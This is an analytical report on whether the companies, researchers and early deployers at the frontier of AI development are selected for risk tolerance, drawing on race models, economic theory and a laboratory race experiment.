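# Are the organizations and people at the frontier of AI selected for risk tolerance?

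## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Frontier AI developers are the few companies with the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon third in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The same Anthropic and OpenAI models topped a separate index mentioned in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Open-weight models, whose trained systems can be downloaded, were well behind. In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed the best of those already released, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, 26 points below the leader.

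Frontier AI companies decide how long to test a new model before release, which uses to block and when to stop training. If they misjudge, some of the harm may fall on people who had no say in these decisions. A recurring worry in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing damage, is that whoever reaches the frontier first will be less cautious than the AI field as a whole. Caution here means how much speed, money or capability an actor gives up to lower the chance of harm. Safety work takes time, so a developer that does less of it may arrive sooner, and the people who worry most about AI may decide never to build it, leaving that work to everyone else. Economists call this kind of process adverse selection, in which entry and exit leave a group with less of a quality that outsiders want it to have.

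### Organizations, researchers and early deployers

Applied to organizations, the claim is that the top-ranked companies are those that gave up the least for safety. Applied to researchers, it is that the people who take and keep frontier jobs think a catastrophe is less likely, or mind the chance of one less, than equally skilled people who work elsewhere. The claim can also be applied to early deployers, the businesses, public agencies and individuals who first give a new system real work, often before anyone knows how it fails. If it holds for them, the first users of a new capability are those least inclined to wait.

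Evidence for one of these versions does not carry over to the others, because a company can make reckless decisions even when its staff are conscientious, and a laboratory that is careful can sell to customers who are not.

All three versions depend on a link between an actor's caution and its chance of ending up in the group. Write *c* for caution and *p* for the chance of reaching the frontier and staying there. Average caution at the frontier then differs from average caution in the whole population by

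average *c* at the frontier − average *c* overall = Cov(*c*, *p*) / average *p*

where Cov, the covariance, is negative if cautious actors get there less often than others and positive if they get there more often. Take an invented population of possible developers. Half are cautious (*c* = 1) and half are not (*c* = 0), and a cautious one has a 5% chance of reaching the frontier against 15% for an incautious one. The covariance is −0.025 and the average chance is 0.10, so the cautious share drops by 0.25, from a half in the population to a quarter at the frontier.

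The chance *p* is the chance of reaching the frontier multiplied by the chance of staying there. If cautious developers reached it a third as often as others but stayed three times as often, there would be no bias. If they stayed more often than that, the frontier would be more cautious than the population. So the argument that caution slows developers down, even if correct, answers only part of the question.

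A selection effect is a difference that arises from who gets into a group and who stays in it. An incentive effect is a change in how the same actor behaves because of its situation, such as having a close rival. Both can make the frontier look reckless from outside, but they call for different remedies. New leadership might fix a selection effect but would do nothing about an incentive effect.

### Four explanations of the same behaviour

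Suppose a company releases a model after less testing than outsiders think wise. At least four explanations fit.

The people who lead frontier AI organizations may be risk-tolerant. Risk tolerance is a preference, a willingness to accept a known chance of loss for a possible gain, and it differs from believing that the chance is small. Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, may be an example. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*, reported that Musk put the chance of AI "going bad" at 10% to 20% while he was raising billions for xAI. At the launch of the company's Grok 4 model the next year, according to Fortune (2025), Musk predicted that AI would most likely be good for humanity and added that, if it was not, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". Public remarks are weak evidence of a person's preferences, but these make it hard to argue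 that Musk continues because he thinks the danger is negligible.

Other builders do think the risk is negligible, or nearly so. An OpenAI employee, commenting on the online essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, guessed that the vast majority of people at the company do not regard existential risk from AI (the risk that it ends or permanently ruins humanity) as serious. The essay uses a toy case to show how a company could fill up with such people. A product has a true 10% chance of causing extinction, and applicants' estimates of that chance vary at random. The company hires those whose estimates are low enough to be acceptable. Every employee then sincerely but wrongly believes that the product is worth building, even though nobody involved particularly likes risk.

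However, belief that the risk is small cannot explain every case. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once told an interviewer that the probability of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". The quotation appears in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

A third possibility is that the harm from these risks falls on others, which economists call an externality. An actor with ordinary risk tolerance and accurate beliefs will take too many risks if others bear the harm. Liability law is the usual corrective, since it makes those who take the risks compensate the people they harm. In 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would weaken this liability. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, a frontier developer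 could not be held responsible for "critical harms" from its model if, among other conditions, it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly. The law professor Gabriel Weil told Fortune (2026) that this amounted to "near total protection from liability" for extreme events. OpenAI argued that the approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people have the technology.

AI companies do not seem to escape all consequences for the harms they cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little sign that the major developers are too poor to pay the damages a court might award, the classic reason liability fails to deter. It still expects developers to escape liability for some harms, especially those that emerge from many AI systems interacting, because a victim would find it very hard to prove which developer caused them.

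Companies also face pressure from rivals. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules by which it handles catastrophic risk, to separate what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped a pledge to pause if its models far outpaced safety research, and quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic warns that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This warning, from a company at the frontier, is close to the claim itself, though Anthropic added that the situation had not yet arisen. Besides rivalry, the company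 cited ambiguous test results, slow governments and security standards that no single firm can meet as reasons for the rewrite.

Rivalry can lead firms to race even if the people running them are not unusually tolerant of risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* presents a model in which, once the number of competing firms passes a critical threshold, all of them race toward artificial general intelligence even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them.

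Individuals rarely fit one explanation. Qureshi, introducing an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun about the people who build advanced AI, lists optimism for humanity, a conviction that the technology is coming regardless, and a wish to secure one's own future before a "permanent underclass" forms. The optimism is a belief about risk, but the wish to secure one's own future is closer to an incentive, and it would also influence someone who was worried about the risk.

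Only explanations based on taste or belief describe lasting traits, so only they can support a selection effect. An externality or a close rival would affect anyone in the job. One way to tell the two kinds of explanation apart is to ask what would happen if only the situation changed.

| Explanation | Replace the leaders with people drawn at random from the field | Remove the close rival | Make the developer pay for all harm |
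|---|---|---|---|
| Taste for risk | More caution | Little change | Some more caution |
| Belief that the risk is small | More caution | Little change | Little change until harm occurs |
| Downside on others | Little change | Little change | More caution |
| Pressure from rivals | Little change | More caution | Some more caution |

The table's distinctions are less clear in practice. An externality is a feature of the situation, but people differ in how much they care about strangers, and a process that sorted them by indifference would also be selection. Beliefs can also change after someone takes a job. A researcher whose salary and shares depend on a product may come to think it is safe. That change is an effect of incentives, but it looks like a trait to anyone who meets the researcher afterwards.

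A laboratory experiment can separate the effect of people's risk preferences from the effect of their situation. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people in pairs and had them choose each round between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe development moved a player one step forward, while Unsafe development moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied the race, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The experimenters also measured each participant's risk preferences with a standard gambling task. Choices in that task should predict Unsafe play if risk preferences drive behaviour, while the rival's moves and the state of the race should predict it if the situation does.

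Players' measured risk preferences did not predict Unsafe play. The opponent's previous move did, as did falling behind, though less robustly. Both findings come from exploratory analyses rather than preregistered tests. Winners tended to have played Unsafe more often than losers, so an observer who met only the winners would have seen an incautious group, even though there was no sign that the race had sorted people by their measured risk preferences. Players who began with Unsafe were more likely to choose it later, so they may have had a lasting trait that the gambling task missed.

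### Risk to oneself and risk to strangers

Most research on risk-taking is about people who risk something of their own, such as a founder's savings, a player's winnings or a volunteer's health. In the race experiment, too, the setback hit the player who had chosen Unsafe. The worry about AI is mainly about risks to other people.

People who put their savings into a new company have agreed to the risk, and the prospect of losing their own money restrains them. A stranger injured by someone else's product never agreed to the risk, and the people who took it are not restrained by a loss that falls on the stranger. Suppose an action brings the person who decides on it a gain *G* and has a probability *p* of causing a loss *L*, of which that person bears only a share *s*. A risk-neutral person who considers only their own interest will act whenever *G* is larger than *p* × *s* × *L*. As *s* shrinks,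 almost any gain is enough, even for someone with no appetite for risk.

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* illustrates the point with a company that must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and a certain loss of 20% of its market share. The company cannot lose more than its entire value, so the end of the world is financially no worse for it than bankruptcy. If its value is proportional to its market share, the gamble has an expected cost of 10% of that value, while the safe option costs 20%. Financial interest alone therefore favours the gamble, though every employee might prefer to lose the market share.

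Accepting danger for oneself and imposing it on others are separate dispositions, and a person can have one without the other. Someone may put their life savings into a start-up but refuse to endanger a neighbour, while a cautious investor may own shares in a factory that poisons a river. Findings about founders or gamblers therefore bear on AI only if people who take large risks with their own property also take them with other people's lives, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

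The distinction between taking a risk and imposing it on others is less clear for an accident that causes human extinction, because the developer would die with everyone else. It still holds, because the developer's life would be one of about eight billion at stake, while the developer's share of the profit, fame or power would be far larger than that.

### Less cautious than whom?

The obvious test is to compare the leading companies with others that build large models, such as Meta, xAI or the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It would support the claim if, at similar levels of capability, the leaders tested less before release than these followers did, or abandoned more of their own safety commitments. Equal or greater care among the leaders would count against it. Outside groups already publish safety grades that allow this kind of comparison. Because the leaders are often richer, the comparison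 should consider what each company gives up for safety relative to its means, rather than the size of its safety team alone.

Even a clear difference between leaders and followers would leave much open, because any selection on entry to the industry would have affected both groups. Similarly, the starting players of a professional basketball team might be no taller than its substitutes, even though basketball selects for tall people. If the leaders turned out to be the most careful of the large developers, the whole industry might still be less careful than those who stayed out of it.

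A wider comparison is between staff at frontier companies and AI researchers in general. If frontier staff gave lower estimates of the chance of catastrophe than researchers who know the technology equally well, that would favour selection by belief, and equal or higher estimates would count against it. Higher estimates would not rule out selection by taste for risk, because someone who expects a 20% chance of disaster and builds anyway may be showing that taste. A useful survey therefore has to measure both how likely respondents think a disaster is and how large a chance of one they would accept.

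The baseline is itself open to doubt. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* pointed out that only about 17% of those invited had answered a much-cited survey of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts. The commenter compared the result to a poll finding that most specialists in the philosophy of religion are theists, which reveals little about philosophers in general because believers are more likely to take up the subject. People may likewise choose AI because of what they already expect from it.

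The comparison closest to the claim is between those who entered and everyone who could have, including those who declined. For researchers, this means people who had, or could have had, an offer from a frontier company. For organizations, it means firms and investors that had the money and skill to build a large model but considered it and decided against it. For deployers, it means hospitals, banks or agencies that could have bought a new system early but waited. The claim gains support if those who declined were already more worried, or less tolerant of risk, before they decided. It loses support if they stayed out because of pay, family or a preference for other work and were as cautious as those who entered. It fails if worried people were more likely to enter, which is possible because some people join AI companies to make the technology safer.

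The test has to measure researchers' views before they take the job, because answers given after some years there mix the views they arrived with and those the job has given them. An ideal study would question everyone as they decide whether to join, then follow those who join and those who don't for years. But nobody keeps a register of people who never applied, and those who publicly explain a refusal probably hold the strongest views, so a sample of known refusers is likely to exaggerate how worried the people who stayed away were.

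## When skipping safety work buys speed

Records of the people and firms that stayed out of AI are scarce, so much of the case for expecting reckless frontrunners rests on theory. The argument that the least careful developer finishes first matters most in a winner-take-all contest, where nearly all the reward goes to the winner. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this reasoning into a small mathematical model that later work on AI races still builds on. The model supports only half of the argument, because racing makes the teams less careful but does not make the winner less careful than the losers.

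### A contest in which safety costs points

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Earlier, *c* stood for caution, which is *s* here. A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

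A team whose own AI succeeds gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward rivals. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who builds the AI, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *μ*, so when *μ* is large, capability matters much more than skipping safety work. All the teams have the same enmity, and none likes risk for its own sake.

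Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when groups knew what money and knowledge they had but not how hard the problem was. Since every team is in the same position, they all choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

To find that *s*, consider a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e*, because it replaces a rival's success with the team's own, and either success happens only with probability *s*. Against this gain of *ε* × *s* × *e*/*μ* stands a cost. In the fraction 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The team stops cutting corners when the gain and the cost are equal:

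*s* × *e*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*)

with a ceiling of 1. No team can then do better by changing course alone, which is what game theorists mean by a Nash equilibrium.

When *e* and *μ* both equal 1, two teams each choose *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win, so it gives up less by skipping safety work, while the gain from skipping it stays the same. A team with no rivals would choose total safety, since it would win regardless.

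Every team in this version is equally careful, so the winner is no more reckless than the losers. The effect in these numbers is therefore entirely an incentive effect, as defined earlier, and isn't evidence that races favour the reckless.

### Why the winner can be the safest team

The result changes when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team will probably win anyway, so it has little to gain from more speed and a lot to lose from a disaster. A weak team is in the opposite position. In equilibrium, a team with capability *x* chooses

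*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

again with a ceiling of 1. Safety therefore rises in proportion to capability. The score *x* − *s* rises with capability too, so the most capable team still wins, and below the ceiling it is also the safest team in the field. If *e* and *μ* are both 1 and there are two teams, average safety is 0.25 while the winner's expected safety is 0.33. With five teams the figures are 0.10 and 0.17.

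Armstrong and colleagues used this case mainly to argue that a race is more dangerous when developers know where they stand. The probability of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five, higher in both cases than when the teams know nothing. The same algebra has an implication for selection that has received less attention. The race makes every team less safe than it would be alone, but the team at the frontier is still more careful than the rest. An observer who compared only the leader with its followers would conclude that the race rewards care.

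Extra competitors can even lower the risk of disaster here, because only weak teams take large risks and they seldom win in a crowded field. When *e* is 0.5 and *μ* is 5, the formula gives a 3% chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3% with five.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, close races are dangerous because the leader chooses less safety when its lead is small. It sets safety at its lead divided by *e*, or at total safety if the lead is larger than *e*, since the second team would then gain nothing by cutting corners to catch up.

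A weakness of the model is that the highest score always wins, so luck plays no part. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their version, two states compete for a dangerous military technology such as advanced AI, and better performance raises a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. A race is called decisive if a small lead makes victory much more likely. When a race is so decisive that luck disappears, and capabilities are public, the paper's equations match those of the older model. The state that is behind then chooses only a fraction 1 − *e* of the leader's safety, so the winner is again the more careful of the two.

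Luck makes that connection less reliable, because a weak state that has cut corners sometimes wins. It also reduces the benefit of cutting corners, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found that less decisive races are usually safer. Public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the American missile programme of the late 1950s as an example of a state taking risks because it thought it was behind. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and built missiles on that assumption. When the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

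### When some teams are careful by nature

The claim about the frontier is largely about lasting differences in how careful teams are, but none of these teams is careful or careless by nature. The calculation below, which is original to this report, keeps the scoring rule of Armstrong and colleagues but treats each team's safety level as a fixed trait.

Suppose that capability and safety both follow normal distributions (bell curves) across teams, with standard deviations *σc* and *σs*, and that neither predicts the other. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its expected safety then lies below the average by

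*m* × *σs*² / √(*σc*² + *σs*²)

where *m* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. The formula has two parts. The winner's score is on average *m* standard deviations above the mean, and one standard deviation of the score is √(*σc*² + *σs*²). Of that advantage, the share that comes from low safety rather than high capability equals safety's share of the variance, *σs*²/(*σc*² + *σs*²). Multiplying the two gives the result.

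With five teams, *m* is 1.163. If teams differ as much in safety as in capability, the winner's expected safety is 0.82*σs* below average, or about the 21st percentile. If capability varies three times as much as safety, the shortfall is 0.37*σs*, or about the 36th percentile.

The strength of selection therefore depends on how large *σc* is relative to *σs*, with both measured in units of progress in the race. *σc* reflects how much differences in caution delay companies, and *σs* reflects how much differences in money, computing power and talent do. If the most careful developer loses a few weeks to safety work while the best-funded one is a year ahead, we can infer little about the winner's caution from its victory.

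Capability and caution may also go together. A rich company can pay for more of both, and some skilled researchers may insist on working somewhere careful. If the correlation between *c* and *s* is *ρ*, the winner's expected safety differs from the average by

*m* × (*ρσcσs* − *σs*²) / √(*σc*² + *σs*² − 2*ρσcσs*)

The winner is more careful than average only when *ρσc* is larger than *σs*. If capability varies three times as much as safety, this requires a correlation above one third. If safety varies at least as much as capability, no correlation is high enough.

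Winner's expected safety relative to the average team, in units of *σs*:

| Number of teams | *σc* = *σs*, no correlation | *σc* = 3*σs*, no correlation | *σc* = 3*σs*, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.40 | −0.18 | +0.11 |
| 5 | −0.82 | −0.37 | +0.22 |
| 10 | −1.09 | −0.49 | +0.29 |
| 100 | −1.77 | −0.79 | +0.47 |

The private-information race meets the same condition. In that model, safety below the ceiling is a fixed fraction of capability, so the correlation between them is 1 and safety varies less than capability.

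The table probably overstates the bias at a real frontier, which usually includes several companies. The three best of ten standard normal draws average about 1.07, and the single best averages about 1.54, so the shortfall in a top three would be roughly a third smaller than in the table's ten-team row. On the other hand, the formula doesn't account for teams that bet on methods with very uncertain results, and those teams also tend to do well when only the top score counts.

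It also assumes that teams never respond to one another. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who do respond to one another and who have lasting differences in how much they value winning compared with survival. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the contest, but the loosest restrictions any player chooses determine the chance of a catastrophe that hits everyone.

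A player with stricter safety standards than its loosest rival faces the same danger as that rival but has a smaller chance of winning, so it benefits from loosening them. In equilibrium all the players choose the same safety level, and only the most reckless player's preferences determine which levels can last. Equally strong players are equally likely to win, so the winner is no more reckless by temperament than the average player. Temperament still matters a great deal in this model, because one reckless player lowers the safety level of all the others, and replacing the leaders of every other company with more cautious people would not raise it.

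### What the race experiment measured

Fernández Domingos and Han ran a two-player race game that closely resembles these models. They simplified it by giving the players equal capability, so only the players' choices could put one ahead of the other.

The main analysis included 338 participants recruited online. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, and tied players split it. Each Unsafe choice moved a player half a step further than a Safe one but raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. A setback wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe.

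Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected risk preferences, measured by having each person pick one of six coin-flip bets, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk. The researchers added the 10% group after the first results surprised them, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

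This null result still limits how large the effect could be. In a regression that also included the rival's last move and the state of the race, the 95% confidence interval excludes an increase of more than about a quarter in the odds of an Unsafe choice between the safest bet and the riskiest. In the same regression, those odds were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had just played Unsafe. But one choice among small bets is a crude measure of a person's taste for risk, and noise in the measure would hide part of any real connection.

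The exploratory findings about rivals and race position are less solid than the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, suggests. The effect of the rival's last move shrinks and narrowly misses statistical significance in a regression that gives each pair its own baseline. Being behind was associated with more Unsafe play after rounds in which both players had played Safe, but this was significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first choice. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimate instead links being behind to less Unsafe play.

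The finding that winners had played Unsafe more often than losers follows from the rules of the game. Both players in a pair play the same number of rounds, and each Unsafe choice adds half a step, so an outright winner must have chosen Unsafe more often. This is the formula above with *σc* set to zero, where selection on behaviour is as strong as possible, yet there was no sign of selection by taste for risk.

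The experimenters assigned everyone to a race, so the results cannot show who would choose to enter one. Tests with language models don't answer that question either. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave models the same game and found no common strategy among them.

### How much haste competition can explain by itself

If ordinary people behave like this for £2, competition might explain most of the apparent recklessness at the frontier. Researchers are using newer economic models to try to estimate how much it explains.

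*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) models firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the industry's total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and artificial general intelligence, if someone builds it, is more likely to end in catastrophe. Wioletta Dziuda, who co-wrote the paper, explained in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026) why firms in a crowded market race even at an expected loss. She reasoned that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well join in and "hope to be the one that wins". A chief executive who warns of extinction and builds anyway may therefore not be unusually tolerant of risk.

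The policy results follow from the same trade-off. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner. In a market with few firms, it can also lower the chance of doom, because firms spend part of the extra resources on safety. A cap on computing power could then raise that chance. In a crowded market, more resources increase the danger. Mergers, binding promises to go slowly and a cautious public project can each help in some conditions. If one firm makes a believable promise to slow down, its rivals slow down too. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, another of the researchers, added that firms may support industry-wide rules because these relieve the pressure on them, so a company's support for regulation is weak evidence that it is cautious by nature.

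The models differ on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. They do in the Chicago model and in the no-information race of Armstrong and colleagues, but in the latter group's private-information race the effect depends on how much skill matters. In Polborn's earlier model, two competitors are the worst case, at least when players value winning much less than survival. Safety uses up no resources in that model, and a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner in a larger field. Counting the companies at the frontier therefore doesn't show how much pressure they are under.

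*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three identical labs moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. If the labs race, they get there in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to serve their joint interest, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4%. The race is this dangerous even though the labs in the model are no more tolerant of risk than anyone else.

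Gan also estimated how much of the extra risk arises because each lab wants the prize for finishing first, and how much arises because each bears only part of the danger it creates. The split depends on which of the two the calculation removes first. Averaged over both orders, the contest for the prize explains 65% of the extra risk. In a milder scenario, where full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest explains 44%, and most of the extra risk comes from danger that falls on others.

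These figures cannot show that selection is unimportant. The 18 months and the 75% come from another group's illustrative scenario, and Gan chose the strength of competition that makes racing labs put half their computing power into capability research. Any haste that the rest of the model doesn't explain is therefore counted as competition, even if it came from leaders who were unusually optimistic or tolerant of risk. A single firm's restraint also helps less in this model than in the Chicago one, because when one lab slows to the safer pace, its rivals slow only part of the way.

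Armstrong and colleagues had their teams choose once, without seeing what the others did. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other as they advance a technology and can stop for good. The paper opens with remarks from January 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that. In the model, if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, both stop by a definite point. A firm is willing to stop there because its rival will notice and, with no one left to race, will want to stop too. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, each firm's racing can keep the other racing until disaster.

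Fudenberg and Koh then supposed that each firm suspects the other of being a type that never stops. In the case they examined, both firms would stop immediately if each could count on the other. With high trust, two rational firms almost never race forever. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, and quicker detection can initially make matters worse because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are rational and would rather stop. A belief that the frontier selects for recklessness could therefore make careful developers race, even if the belief is false.

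## When only the top result counts

Even if safety work took no time, the developers at the frontier might not be typical of those who tried to reach it. When many actors compete and only the best result counts, the winner tends to be one of those whose results vary most, because an actor whose projects either fail or succeed spectacularly is more likely to produce the best result. This effect favours people who take risks in general, but someone who takes risks on a technology is not necessarily careless with the public.

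### Ninety steady teams and ten gamblers

In an example made up for this report, a hundred teams each produce one result, and the highest wins. Every team's result follows a bell curve with an average of 0, and no team's result affects another's. Ninety teams are steady, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1, and ten are gamblers, with a standard deviation of 2.

Let *M* be the best of the ten gamblers' results, and let Φ(*x*) be the chance that a single steady team scores below *x*. A gambler wins if all ninety steady teams score below *M*, so

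chance that a gambler comes first = average of Φ(*M*)⁹⁰

Gamblers are a tenth of the field but win 68% of the time, as calculated by numerical integration. They also take an average of 1.4 of the top three places.

The result depends heavily on how many teams compete. The last column of the table shows the case where the gamblers' average result is lower by one standard deviation of a steady team's results.

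| Steady teams | Gamblers | A gambler comes first, equal averages | A gambler comes first, gamblers worse on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 24% | 12% |
| 90 | 10 | 68% | 36% |
| 900 | 100 | 99% | 81% |

When one steady team competes against one gambler with the same average result, each wins half the time. In a field of a thousand, a gambler usually wins, even though the gamblers are clearly worse on average.

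The organization theorist James March (1991), in *Exploration & Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, compared one organization with a number of identical rivals. As the number of rivals grows, the organization's chance of finishing first depends more on the spread of its results, and in the limit its average becomes irrelevant. Knowledge usually makes performance both better on average and more reliable. March concluded that if the added reliability removes the best outcomes along with the worst, an organization that learns more may be less likely to come first.

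When there are only two rivals, the weaker one can improve its chance of winning by gambling, even though it remains the underdog. March also wrote that a change in spread has no effect between two rivals, but that is true only of which one is the favourite. If the weaker rival's average is one standard deviation below the other's, doubling its own spread raises its chance of winning from 24% to 33%. Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, point out that weak firms therefore have a motive to take excessive risks when competition is intense. So a bold bet by a company at the frontier may reflect the incentives of its position at the time rather than a lasting taste for gambling.

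March also noted that a wide spread is a disadvantage when the aim is to avoid finishing last. This matters because companies have to stay at the frontier as well as reach it. Suppose that any team in the example that scores below −2 goes out of business. In each round, a steady team has a 2.3% chance of failing this way and a gambler has a 15.9% chance. After five independent rounds, about 80 of the 90 steady teams remain but only about 4 of the 10 gamblers. A gambler then wins the sixth round 39% of the time, down from 68% in the first. Repeated contests therefore weaken the bias if failing teams go out of business, but not if investors kept rescuing the gamblers.

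### Do winner-take-all contests leave only risk-takers?

In *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, Dekel and Scotchmer (1999) used an evolutionary model to test economists' long-held suspicion that contests such as patent races eventually leave only risk-takers. They found that this happens only under certain conditions.

Each player in the model inherits one lottery from a finite set and can't switch to another. In every generation, an infinite population forms random groups of *m* players, and each player draws an outcome from its lottery. The player with the highest outcome in a group has *m* offspring, who inherit its lottery, and the others have none. Evolution selects a lottery if the share of players who have it approaches 100%. Players never respond to one another or to their position, so any change in the population comes from selection alone.

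The conjecture can fail in small groups. One of Dekel and Scotchmer's examples compares a guaranteed 1 with a gamble that pays 0.25 two-thirds of the time and 2.5 otherwise. Both average 1, but in a group of two the safe player beats the gambler two times in three, so the safe choice takes over. A different gamble with the same average, paying 1.5 two-thirds of the time and 0 otherwise, beats the safe choice equally often. In pairs, evolution favours whichever choice usually comes out ahead, whether it is riskier or safer.

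When *k* gamblers taking the first gamble meet *m* − *k* safe players, one of the gamblers wins with probability 1 − (⅔)*ᵏ*. The gamble spreads if this probability exceeds the gamblers' share of the group, *k*/*m*. As a result, the safe choice wins out in groups of two or three, the two coexist in groups of four, and the gamble takes over in groups of five or more.

Dekel and Scotchmer proved that, for large groups in general, evolution selects a lottery that "tail dominates" all the others. One lottery tail dominates another if it has a better chance of exceeding some high outcome and at least as good a chance of exceeding every outcome above that. If two lotteries have the same average and one is riskier in the standard economic sense, the riskier one tail dominates. So the conjecture is right for large groups, with two qualifications. First, a lottery that is better at every level also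 tail dominates, so a winner may owe its success to ability. Second, the bottom of the distribution makes no difference, so a large contest rewards the chance of a huge success whether or not it comes with a chance of disaster.

The conjecture is weakest in a single contest that includes everyone, although that is where it seems most obvious. Dekel and Scotchmer modelled this case by letting one winner produce the whole next generation, with occasional mutations. Suppose one lottery pays 1 or 2 with equal probability and another pays 0 or 2. The first is better and tail dominates, and it would take over if people competed in separate groups. In one large contest, however, somebody almost always draws a 2, and the winner is determined by chance among those who did. The population then spends about half its time with each lottery.

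Dekel and Scotchmer could guarantee selection in this setting only under a stronger condition, that one lottery can produce outcomes above the other's maximum. A large population with rare enough mutations will then almost always consist of players who choose that lottery. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The bell curves in the example above don't meet it because they have no maximum, but gamblers still win nearly every contest among a thousand teams.

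AI development is more like the single contest than many separate ones, since the leading developers all compete with one another. It also lacks a close equivalent of reproduction. Investors may fund companies that look like the last winner, and rivals may copy its methods, but neither necessarily reproduces its attitude to risk. Dekel and Scotchmer applied their model to whether human males evolved to take risks, and they called their evidence for that "at best indirect".

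### What winning reveals about ability

If success partly reflects a willingness to gamble, a company's record is weaker evidence that its leaders are good at judging risks. Greater successes are also more likely to have come from gambles. In the example with a hundred teams, a team that scores 2.5 has a 37% chance of being a gambler, and a team that scores 4 has a 96% chance.

Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 that the highest performers may be less able, on average, than those just below them. A post on the blog Oikofuge, *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, explains their two models. In one, agents with different levels of skill go through repeated trials, and each success makes the next more likely. Without this feedback, the number of successes rises steadily with skill. With strong feedback, agents with extreme success have less skill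 on average than agents with moderate success. Highly skilled agents are rare and would do well even without early luck, while moderately skilled agents are so common that the few who get lucky early fill much of the top. The other model replaces feedback with random noise and produces a similar pattern.

This reversal doesn't happen with every kind of luck. If skill and luck both follow bell curves and luck has the same spread for everyone, a higher result always implies higher expected skill. The reversal can happen only if luck can reach greater extremes than skill, for instance because feedback is much stronger for some agents than for others.

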